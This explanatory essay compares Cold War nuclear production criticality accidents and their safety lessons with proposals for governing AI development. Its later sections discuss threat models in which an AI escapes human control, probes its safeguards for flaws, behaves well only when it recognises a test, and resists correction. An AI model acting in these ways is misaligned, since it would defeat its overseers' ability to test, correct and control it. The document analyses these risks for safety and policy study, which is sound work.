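# Which lessons of nuclear production accidents apply to AI development, and which do not

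## Nuclear production accidents and the lessons drawn from them

Nuclear production plants make and process the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. During the Cold War they had fires, explosions and accidental chain reactions, and engineers developed safety practices in response. Some writers now want artificial intelligence (AI) companies to adopt those practices. Others object that the practices depend on features of radiation that AI does not share: instruments can detect radiation, it weakens with distance, and it does not change when observed.

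### What the plants did

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raised that share, to around 90 per cent for weapons. Production reactors made plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Chemical plants dissolved the irradiated uranium in acid and separated the plutonium from it. Much of the remaining work was also wet chemistry, including purifying solutions, converting them to metal, and recovering valuable material from scrap, crucibles and filters.

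Six years after the discovery of fission, the United States was running a vast enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and three plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, as Paxton recalled in *Early History of Criticality Safety*. The Soviet Union started its first production plant, Mayak, in the southern Urals in 1948. "Production accidents" are accidents at plants like these, not at power stations or with finished weapons.

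### Radiation and dose

Unstable atoms give off radiation in the form of particles and rays as they decay. Radiation is ionising if it carries enough energy to knock electrons off the atoms in its path, which is how it damages living cells. ISHN, an industrial safety trade magazine, notes that instruments can detect it in tiny quantities.

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. A gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of body. Neutrons do more harm than gamma rays for the same absorbed energy, so specialists weight that energy for its biological effect and give the resulting dose in sieverts. (Older accident reports use the rad, which is 0.01 gray, and the rem, which is 0.01 sievert.) *A Tale of Two Forests*, an article on the land around Chernobyl and Fukushima, puts the average person's dose from natural sources at about 2.4 millisieverts a year. The World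 Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives 100 millisieverts as the lowest dose at which researchers have detected extra cancers. Above that level, the probability of cancer rises with dose, but its severity does not. Several sieverts at once cause acute radiation sickness and often kill.

Early production workers received doses high on this scale. At Mayak, the average external dose was around 200 milligrays a year or higher until 1953, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, a study of the closed city that housed the workforce.

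Two production accidents in the autumn of 1957 spread radioactive material well beyond the plants. At Windscale in north-west England, the core of a reactor built to make plutonium for defence caught fire. Operators saw the temperature rising on their instruments and turned on fans, which fed the flames, according to Hampshire's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025). The fire released up to 1,800 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels) of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. The authorities destroyed about a month's milk from the surrounding 200 square miles, according to the chemistry review *Airborne Radioiodine*.

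In the Kyshtym accident at Mayak, cooling failed in a tank of liquid waste and the tank exploded. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the release at about 740,000 terabecquerels, along a track about 300 kilometres long. The authorities eventually evacuated 10,200 people, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*.

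The fullest set of written lessons comes from smaller accidents that, unlike these two, were runaway chain reactions. They seldom harmed anyone outside the room.

### How a chain reaction starts by accident

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each of these may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing a split, or escape from the vessel. The ratio of the neutrons in one generation to those in the generation before is called k. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1 (a state called criticality), and grows if k is above 1. With k at 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 20,000-fold in a thousand generations. Nearly all neutrons are prompt, meaning they emerge almost immediately, but fewer than one in a hundred emerges after a delay of up to a minute or so.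 Power climbs fairly slowly while the chain reaction still needs these delayed neutrons, but it can climb within thousandths of a second once the prompt neutrons are enough to sustain the reaction.

Reactor operators hold k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, at 1 behind heavy shielding. In a chemical plant, k should stay well below 1. A criticality accident is an unintended chain reaction that begins when k reaches 1. Hydrogen in water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split nuclei more readily, so a solution needs far less fissile material to reach criticality than solid metal does. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) is a history that Los Alamos National Laboratory compiled with Russian specialists. It estimated the critical mass of a sphere at about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium for the solution in one accident and about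 9 kilograms for the metal in another.

Shape also affects whether material can sustain a chain reaction, because neutrons leak out of thin layers and narrow pipes. In December 1958 a tank at Los Alamos held a layer of plutonium-bearing solvent 203 millimetres deep, seven millimetres short of the critical depth. When the stirrer started, it pushed liquid up the tank wall and thickened the middle of the layer, and a chain reaction followed in about a second. The operator looking through the sight glass received roughly 120 sieverts to the upper body and died 36 hours later. Engineers use this leakage to prevent accidents by building vessels of favourable geometry, which are so narrow or so flat that the material intended for them cannot sustain a chain reaction.

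A person standing near fissile material can be enough to start a chain reaction, because the human body reflects neutrons. At Mayak in January 1958, three experimenters grew tired of draining a vessel of uranium solution bottle by bottle, so they unbolted it and lifted it to pour out the rest. Their bodies reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution as the liquid changed shape. Together these effects started a chain reaction, and all three experimenters died within six days.

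Such accidents are usually self-limiting. Heat and gas bubbles make the solution less dense until k drops below 1, but the reaction may start again when the bubbles escape and the liquid cools. In January 1963, a collection vessel at the Siberian Chemical Combine had nine bursts in about ten hours. *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), from the American Nuclear Society's NCSD Education Committee, puts the dose from a typical accident of 10¹⁷ fissions at about 200 grays one foot away, many times a fatal dose. The people who died had stood within about a metre, and those with serious but survivable exposures had stood within about five metres.

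### The causes in the Los Alamos review

McLaughlin and colleagues described 22 criticality accidents that happened in process plants between 1953 and 1999. Thirteen were in Russia, seven in the United States, and one each in Britain and Japan. Nine people died, and three survivors lost limbs. A few of the plants made reactor fuel rather than weapons material, but the chemistry and the hazard were the same. The workers in the Japanese accident, for example, were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor.

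The authors judged the human element dominant in all 22 accidents and found that supervisors, senior managers and regulators shared responsibility for each one. No accident had a single cause. None was due solely to equipment failure, and none resulted from a wrong calculation by the criticality analyst, the specialist who works out how much material a vessel may safely hold. None involved new physics.

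In the earliest case, several causes combined. Mayak's rules allowed 500 grams of plutonium in a storage vessel and required certain vessels to stay empty. By 15 March 1953 staff were ignoring both rules. Somebody had also moved five litres of solution into vessel 18 without recording it, so the log showed the vessel as empty when two operators pumped the contents of two others into it. According to the log, vessel 18 should then have held 624 grams, which was over the limit but not enough to go critical. It actually held about 842 grams, and later experiments and calculations put the critical amount at about 825. The liquid foamed and grew hot. The operators had no training in criticality, the building had no alarm, and neither man understood what he had seen. They pumped the solution back, told nobody and finished the shift. Two days later one of them, who had absorbed about 10 grays, fell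 ill, and he later lost both legs.

The findings on equipment and calculation apply more narrowly than they first seem to. At the Idaho Chemical Processing Plant in 1978, water leaked through a valve for about a month and diluted a chemical that kept uranium from building up in a purification column. The density alarm on the chemical's tank did not work, and the recorder that charted the tank's level had run out of paper, which nobody replaced. Staff skipped a sampling step that would have revealed the dilution, and the copy of the procedure on the plant floor was an old version without that step. Uranium in the column rose from under one kilogram to about ten. Four years earlier, safety analysts had identified the danger of dilution. Their calculations were sound, but they had wrongly assumed that the flow of the chemical would also have to stop.

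A similar accident happened at Novosibirsk in 1997. The designers had calculated that a pair of flat tanks would need more than 100 kilograms of uranium-235 to go critical. But the tanks had bulged until in places they were a third thicker than designed, and a uranium crust had been growing inside them for years. Workers later recovered about 24 kilograms of uranium. McLaughlin and colleagues described the accident as perhaps a mixture of complacency and vessel failure, which is slightly at odds with their statement that equipment failure was at most a minor factor in every accident. Across the cases, broken equipment did harm only where people had stopped checking it.

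Fifteen of the 22 accidents happened between April 1957 and December 1965, the peak years of the Cold War, when output came first. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all Soviet process vessels had unfavourable shapes, because big round tanks hold more and so allow higher output. Operators were also under pressure. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in 1978, an operator in a hurry broke the rules by asking a colleague to help move plutonium ingots between containers that could hold one each. The colleague misunderstood the spoken instructions, four ingots ended up together, and the operator lost both arms to the elbow in the resulting accident.

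Haste can also arise without an arms race. McKamy (2016), in *Lessons Learned from the Rocky Flats Building 771 Near Miss Criticality Accident*, gives an eyewitness history of a near miss at a Colorado weapons plant that in 1993 was speeding up the closure of a building full of concentrated solution. McKamy presents the events leading up to the near miss as warning signs for managers.

The verdict that people were the dominant cause is weak evidence about blame. The six authors called their own process subjective, since records described what operators did but seldom what they were thinking. They also studied only accidents, so their cases cannot show how often the same shortcuts caused no harm. And in plants where workers carried solutions in bottles, almost any failure would involve a worker. The verdict is much better evidence about where a plant could have interrupted the events leading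 to an accident, because the case histories show the missed chances one by one.

### The lessons

McLaughlin and colleagues drew eighteen lessons, twelve for plant operations and six for supervisors, managers and regulators. Seven matter most for AI because people disagree about whether they apply to it. The seven require different conditions to work.

| Lesson | What it asks of a plant | What it depends on |
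|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Detectors that sound when a chain reaction begins, and immediate evacuation | Detecting the hazard |
| Material accounting | A running record of where all the fissile material is, with checks on pipes and vessels | Detecting the hazard |
| Safe vessel design | Vessels of favourable geometry wherever concentrated solution might collect | Knowing the physics in advance |
| Written procedures | Instructions, data and changes in writing, which staff understand and follow | Organisation |
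| Power to stop work | Operators who know the hazard and may halt a job | Organisation |
| Self-reporting without punishment | Rules that favour learning from a mistake over penalising it | Organisation |
| Informed regulators | Inspectors who know the process and see the work done | Organisation |

An alarm and a prompt evacuation saved at least one life at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge in June 1958. Uranium solution had leaked through a valve into a pipe that workers believed held only water, and they drained it into an ordinary 55-gallon drum. The man beside the drum saw yellow-brown fumes, stepped back and then saw a blue flash. The alarm sounded almost at once and everybody left, while the reaction went on for about twenty minutes. By Y-12's own account, the accident also led to the work on international criticality standards. However, this kind of alarm only limits the dose after a reaction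 has begun, and it works only if people trust it. At the Idaho plant in 1959, local radiation alarms went off so often that operators had learned to wait for the second or third before leaving.

Accounting for nuclear material can reveal a problem before there is any reaction to detect, but its reliability depends on the measurements behind it. In April 1957 a Mayak operator died after uranium formed a crust inside a vessel that was hard to see into. He had broken no rule. The plant limited each batch to 800 grams and compared what went in with what came out. If the difference was under five per cent, the next batch could start. Nobody added up the differences, and more than three kilograms had collected by the day of the accident.

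Favourable geometry needs no instruments while the plant is running, because a narrow pipe leaks neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them. Its designers must know beforehand which shapes are safe, and they learned this from experiments and from theory that held good in every accident. Plants were slow to adopt favourable geometry because it cost money and reduced output. A safety committee at Los Alamos had reviewed the plutonium area about a month before the stirrer accident, and the laboratory already planned to replace the large tanks with narrow pipes. Managers thought the existing rules would be enough for the six to eight months until the pipes arrived. Russian plants had replaced more than 95 per cent of their unfavourable vessels by 1968. But a vessel can lose its safe shape, as the tanks at Novosibirsk did when they bulged, and enough safe vessels standing close together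 can still go critical.

Two mix-ups over the telephone are part of the case for putting information in writing. In 1965 a Mayak operator rang the laboratory for the uranium content of batch 1726 and was given the figure for batch 1826, which he wrote on the label. The true value was 44 per cent, about 138 times as high. A similar mix-up had helped to cause the Siberian accident of January 1963. The lesson concerns how people pass information to one another and does not involve detectors.

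An accident at Mayak in December 1968 bears on both the power to stop work and the freedom to report a mistake. A shift supervisor found a tank about 80 grams over its 400-gram plutonium limit, with an unexpected layer of solvent on top. Against regulations, he had two operators draw the solvent off with hoses into a glass bottle and pour it into a 60-litre vessel. The second bottleful started a chain reaction, and one operator later lost both legs and a hand. After the evacuation, the official in charge of radiation control forbade anyone to go back in. The supervisor tricked him into leaving, entered alone and disturbed the vessel, setting off a larger burst that killed the supervisor about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues blamed at least one death on a supervisor's eagerness to bring a process back within limits before management found out, a description that fits this accident.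 They concluded that rules should encourage people to report upsets and that operators should be free to halt a job. Both measures depend on somebody noticing a problem, but where there is no instrument to detect it, a person's worry is enough.

Regulatory oversight was poor in two of the cases. At Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, staff began washing a contaminated solvent in an open tank, a process their licence did not cover. In July 1964 an operator mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium solution for the solvent, poured it into the tank and received a fatal dose of radiation. The plant had been running for 131 days, and no inspector had yet visited. At Novosibirsk the plant had switched from 36 to 90 per cent enriched uranium without consulting the regulator, who still did not know of the changed limits more than ten years later. McLaughlin and colleagues want supervisors and inspectors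 to ask themselves, "When was the last time I saw the job being performed properly?"

The review attributed a roughly tenfold fall in the accident rate after the mid-1960s to such changes, along with specialist staff and published standards. *DOE Review of Criticality Accidents* (2001), a message to an association of internet network operators, recommended the review's chapter on lessons for what it showed about underlying causes, and told anyone who was not a nuclear engineer to skip the rest.

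### Terms for AI systems

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that takes in inputs and generates outputs. During this learning, called training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come closer to what the developers want. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some developers publish their weights for download.

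An agent is an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. For example, it may create files, use websites or hand work to other agents. An agent chooses its next step, whereas the solution in a nuclear production plant could only flow where pipes, leaks and people took it.

Nobody sets a model's weights by hand, so developers cannot learn from a design document what the model will do and have to test it. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or what it tends to do. They are AI developers' closest equivalent to the plants' radiation readings, but they are less established as measurements. Bengio and colleagues call the field immature. They note that a result may depend heavily on how the testers set up the system, and that agents are often less reliable at real work than one would expect from their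 test scores.

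## The case that the lessons transfer to AI

The Los Alamos review found that poor management, neglected procedures and pressure for output caused the production accidents. If that is right, how people handle a hazard may matter more than its physics. AI companies also have deadlines, shortcuts and managers who would rather not hear about problems. On this view, they can fail in the ways the plants did, and similar remedies should help.

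*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest version of this argument. It compares disasters in several industries and concludes that people usually knew about the hazard beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. At Chernobyl, the plant delayed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their quarterly quotas, and the night shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Banks and reactors work so differently that this resemblance is good evidence that organisational causes recur across technologies.

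Kroll and colleagues see the same conditions in AI companies. Staff targets reward releases and growth, safety reviewers cannot veto a launch, and findings about harm go through lawyers and press officers. They reject the idea that AI is so new that engineers must reinvent safety from scratch. Other evidence suggests that the basic organisational work is often missing. Bengio and colleagues report that audits of AI organisations are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers, and eight of them got 10 per cent or less for risk culture. (Those scores reflect what companies have written down, which may differ from how their staff behave.)

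Criticality accidents became rarer as standards and oversight improved, which gives this view some support. But the NCSD Education Committee also credits better hazard assessment and more robust design, which both draw on knowledge of the physics.

One AI case that Kroll and colleagues describe fits their argument less well. A healthcare model selected patients for extra care, using the past cost of their treatment to estimate how ill they were. American health services spend less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had worried about bias but missed it because they chose the wrong measure. A culture that welcomed bad news would not have helped much, since nobody knew about the bias.

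### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

The first three groups contain many warnings. One work on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, found that Soviet spies had defeated the project's secrecy. It concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave them little time. Several works examine proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Most of these works stress that software is much harder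 to monitor than uranium.

Hatz calls the fourth group "quite optimistic". Its authors think governments can adapt rules that already work for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance to AI. Regulation is also easier than a treaty in one respect, because a government can license, inspect and fine a company on its own territory without needing rival states to agree and then let one another check. But Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, which left out anyone who had studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. That makes her review weaker evidence that the proposals would work, though it is still a good guide to what people propose.

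Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can be useful even where the two domains differ. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. It can also show what will not work. For example, some researchers who doubted that inspectors could track AI software turned to controlling advanced computer chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. This is a sound defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI developers should adopt nuclear practice, because Hatz also counts finding that a practice fails to transfer as a useful lesson.

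### Risk limits fixed in advance

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of serious risk and that developers show they are below it before they go ahead. The proposal is based partly on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's illustrative limits for AI are 1 in 100,000 for a biological weapon made with AI help or for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Unlike the reactor limit, these do not specify a time period, so a regulator would first have to decide whether they applied to a year, a model or the whole industry.

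*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) focuses more on who sets the limits. It cites Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr distinguished the risk a society will tolerate from the threshold at which somebody must act to reduce it. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and society should decide what is acceptable.

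Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both jobs and justify loose limits by pointing to a race with China. They reject the comparison with the nuclear arms race, arguing that AI is a tool for automation and decision support, not a weapon. They add that Starr worked during a real arms race and still did not base his limits on it. Their position shows that someone can want nuclear safety methods for AI without believing that AI resembles a nuclear weapon.

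*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, developers would have to prove that they met that standard, and governments would need enough expertise to check the proof.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes two ways a developer could apply such a limit. The developer could estimate the risk from a model and compare the estimate with the limit. Or it could use the limit to work out which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and then test for those abilities. The second way gives staff something to test, but somebody still has to judge how much risk a given ability creates.

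### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched one for the most capable general-purpose models. It has four parts:

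- **Scope:** the model, its safeguards and who may use it.
- **Objective:** a chance below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths.
- **Argument:** the model cannot cause such harm even if it tries, because it lacks the necessary abilities.
- **Evidence:** test results, reports from outside testers, and experts' views on which abilities would be dangerous.

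Nobody could observe an event that rare in testing, so the argument has to connect the test results to the number. In the sketch, experts name the dangerous abilities, and tests then show that the model does not have them. The developer adds a margin for expected improvements and writes a new case once the model exceeds it. Buhl and colleagues do not claim this would be good enough for a real model, and they accept that the argument fails once a model has the dangerous abilities. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use those abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to do this reliably.

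Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep revising it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and they rest largely on tests that found nothing wrong. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through choices throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues add that researchers often justify AI safety cases by pointing to the record of safety cases in other industries. That justification fails if the AI version leaves out what those industries did.

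Khlaaf and Myers West make a related complaint about Google DeepMind's safety framework, which in their reading uses safety cases to help set targets. In traditional practice, a separate analysis sets the target and the safety case shows that the system meets it. A developer that does both in one document can choose a target it already knows it will meet.

Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even outside AI, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics say they can give false assurance because a good safety case is hard to write and review.

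### Incident reporting and liability

The Windscale fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The later *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* dealt with the reporting of dangerous occurrences and the operator's cover for compensation. Researchers have proposed both for AI. According to Hatz, Ortega (2025) studied incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation and recommended that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report.

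In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes applying nuclear power's liability rules to AI. The developer alone would pay for a catastrophe, up to a fixed cap, even if it had not been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Without insurance, a company has little reason to worry about damage far beyond what it could pay. Trout also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that insurance premiums would make them pay for some of that danger in advance.

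Insurers would also have a reason to inspect. In American nuclear power, one mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility did not act on its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout expects AI insurers to play a similar role. They would have few past catastrophes to learn from, so they would have to study how one might happen.

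In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) call nuclear energy the closest parallel to advanced AI among the four industries they examined. They compare a reactor meltdown to an AI system that takes control against its developers' wishes. They would hold AI companies responsible for misuse of their systems, much as a nuclear operator with inadequate security is liable for harm that outsiders cause. They also want AI companies to record how they weighed risks against other goals. They note that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear governance had encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while formal compliance continued.

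Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is common. In a 1932 case, a court found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly went without one. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge the weakness of the nuclear model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American industry must pay after an accident, however great the damage.

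Insurers and courts would need to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over the definition. Trout's scheme would cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe as well as those that did. A nuclear inspector can work out how close a tank came to criticality, but it is less clear how an insurer would determine how close an AI system came to disaster.

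### A centralised AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features for a project in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. It takes no position on whether the government should do this. Such a project would resemble the nuclear weapons programme more than today's AI companies do, and several of the proposed features have nuclear precedents.

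A board of technical experts would approve or block the training of large new models and certain uses of them inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse bases its membership partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees America's nuclear weapons plants. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas her board's decisions would be binding. Staff would have to present a safety case before training a model, before using it internally, and each time they wanted to give it more access. They would need more than a simple majority of the board to proceed.

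Any technical worker could stop a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Workers who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to an independent panel, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees can, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. These measures quite closely follow the Los Alamos review's advice on stopping work and reporting problems.

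Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a clear advantage of a single project is that it could set its own limits for pausing without losing ground to a less careful company. The early Soviet production plants give reason to doubt this, because they were part of a government programme without commercial competitors and still put output before safety during the arms race. She recognises that fear of foreign rivals could push an AI project to accept more risk, and she proposes the repeated safety cases and board votes partly to guard against this.

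### Knowing when a system has crossed a limit

Most of these proposals assume that somebody can tell when an AI system has crossed a limit. A regulator needs to know this to enforce a risk threshold, and a board needs to know it to decide whether to pause. The right to stop work is an exception, since a worried employee can use it without a measurement.

The assumption does not require an equivalent of the radiation detector. Engineers check a reactor's core-damage limit by calculating the figure from the ways pumps, valves and people can fail, rather than by watching the reactor for 10,000 years. They can do this because they understand how those failures lead to a damaged core. AI developers have no comparably reliable way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a test result. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that methods for forecasting such events are not well established and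 that experts disagree widely about how likely they are.

She concludes that if staff cannot make a convincing safety case, whether because the model is dangerous or because nobody knows how to judge it, the project should not go on. She expects that pauses would probably be necessary. This burden of proof would protect people even when the danger could not be measured, provided the project actually stopped. Stopping for that reason would take more restraint than the managers at Los Alamos showed in 1958, when they kept using their large tanks while they waited for safer pipes.

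## The case that AI hazards are too different

Critics of the nuclear comparison agree that nobody can reliably say when an AI system has become dangerous, but they expect different kinds of danger. Some think AI will be harder to keep safe than anything nuclear, because a single failure could kill everyone. Others think dramatic accidents are the wrong model, because AI gradually harms many people who may never know that it harmed them.

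### Yudkowsky and Soares on bombs and reactors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all of humanity together. Because developers train models instead of writing goals into them, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made with current methods to have goals nobody intended, and to kill everyone in pursuit of them.

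On the book's website, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* lists contrasts with nuclear weapons. Bombs are not smarter than humanity and do not copy or improve themselves, and most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors. A longer version of Yudkowsky's list adds that engineers can calculate a bomb's power before setting it off, that weapons factories are fairly easy to spot, and that making one bomb does not let anyone immediately deploy 100,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI could in principle be the easier problem, because people who fully understood how to craft an AI could choose much of how it thinks, while nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they say nobody is close to understanding AI that well.

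Those contrasts compare AI with nuclear weapons, but production accidents happened in factories. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also on the book's website, offers a closer comparison. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and 45,000 graphite blocks under the stands of a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The pile had no containment building, and school dropouts waiting for their military draft stacked the blocks. But Fermi knew how each layer would affect the neutron ratio, k. On 2 December he predicted that pulling a control rod out another twelve inches would make the radioactivity climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level, and then he shut the pile down.

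Fermi had raised k to 1.0006. At about 1.0065, where prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, nobody could have controlled it. He knew where that limit was and stayed well below it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks would have done little to protect a team that did not know why the bricks grew warm.

AI developers have no equivalent of k. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, points out in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction runs away, while nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. There may not be one, but Yudkowsky has long argued that there could be. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains the analogy. A pile does very little as people add material, until it reaches critical mass and the reaction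 outpaces them. An AI might likewise seem unremarkable until it became good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each improvement helping it make the next.

The production accidents support only part of this argument. Favourable geometry depended on theory, and AI developers have no comparable theory. But people died even in plants where somebody understood the physics, because that person was elsewhere or the log was wrong. Chicago was a single experiment supervised by Fermi, who understood it best, whereas Mayak ran shift after shift with untrained operators. If Fermi had been mistaken, somebody could still have dumped cadmium into the pile to absorb neutrons.

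Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fermi could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because its designers thought that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert. A comparable surprise in Fermi's Chicago reactor might have pushed k, the neutron multiplication factor, up faster than a person could react. But they insist that the stakes are different, because Fermi was risking a city and they believe that the developers of a superintelligence would be risking the human species.

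### A hazard that may work against its operators

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's comparison of superintelligence with three kinds of engineering: space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers often discover a probe's defects only after launch, when they can no longer reach it. Reactors can run away faster than people respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker, which might be the very superintelligence that the defences are meant to contain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the book, writes in *Book Review* that an attacker, given time and resources, will find the one situation out of billions in which the defence fails.

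An AI system with goals of its own could search for flaws in its safeguards, and it could behave well during a test because it recognised the test. Nothing in a nuclear plant behaves like this. In the 1958 accident at Y-12, uranium solution leaked through a valve.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, the central difficulty is that developers can safely experiment only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, but what they learn must hold for an AI that is strong enough to do both. In a hypothetical example from the website, which a reader posted in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, colleagues test whether Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

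Measurement does not solve the problem if nobody knows what the readings mean. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the *Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted sensors to the hull and told critics they would reveal any weakness in time. In 2018 the company's director of marine operations warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds and refused to authorise crewed tests without a scan for flaws. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more deep dives and then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

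Yudkowsky and Soares think OceanGate lacked a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls, which it needed to recognize dangerous readings, and that AI developers have the same gap. But the director had judged the danger correctly without that theory, and the company got rid of him. A rule letting him halt the dives, like the one the Los Alamos review recommended for plant operators, might have saved five lives. The example therefore also supports the case for AI companies adopting nuclear practice.

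Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI developers will learn from accidents as other engineers have. In *Will there be warning shots?* they describe the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. Engineers concluded that damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line probably started the fire, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin made it worse. Six of the next seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, they argue, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. They also do not expect small disasters to give adequate warning of large ones. In their view, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, and a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could defeat and study.

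### Disputes about the gap between testing and use

Kraus objects that the list of contrasts with nuclear weapons "is simply another analogy". One could counter the list with a contrast that makes AI look safer, since nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives, whereas AI so far descends mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus also questions why there should be a sharp boundary between AI weak enough to study and AI too strong to correct. If abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer.

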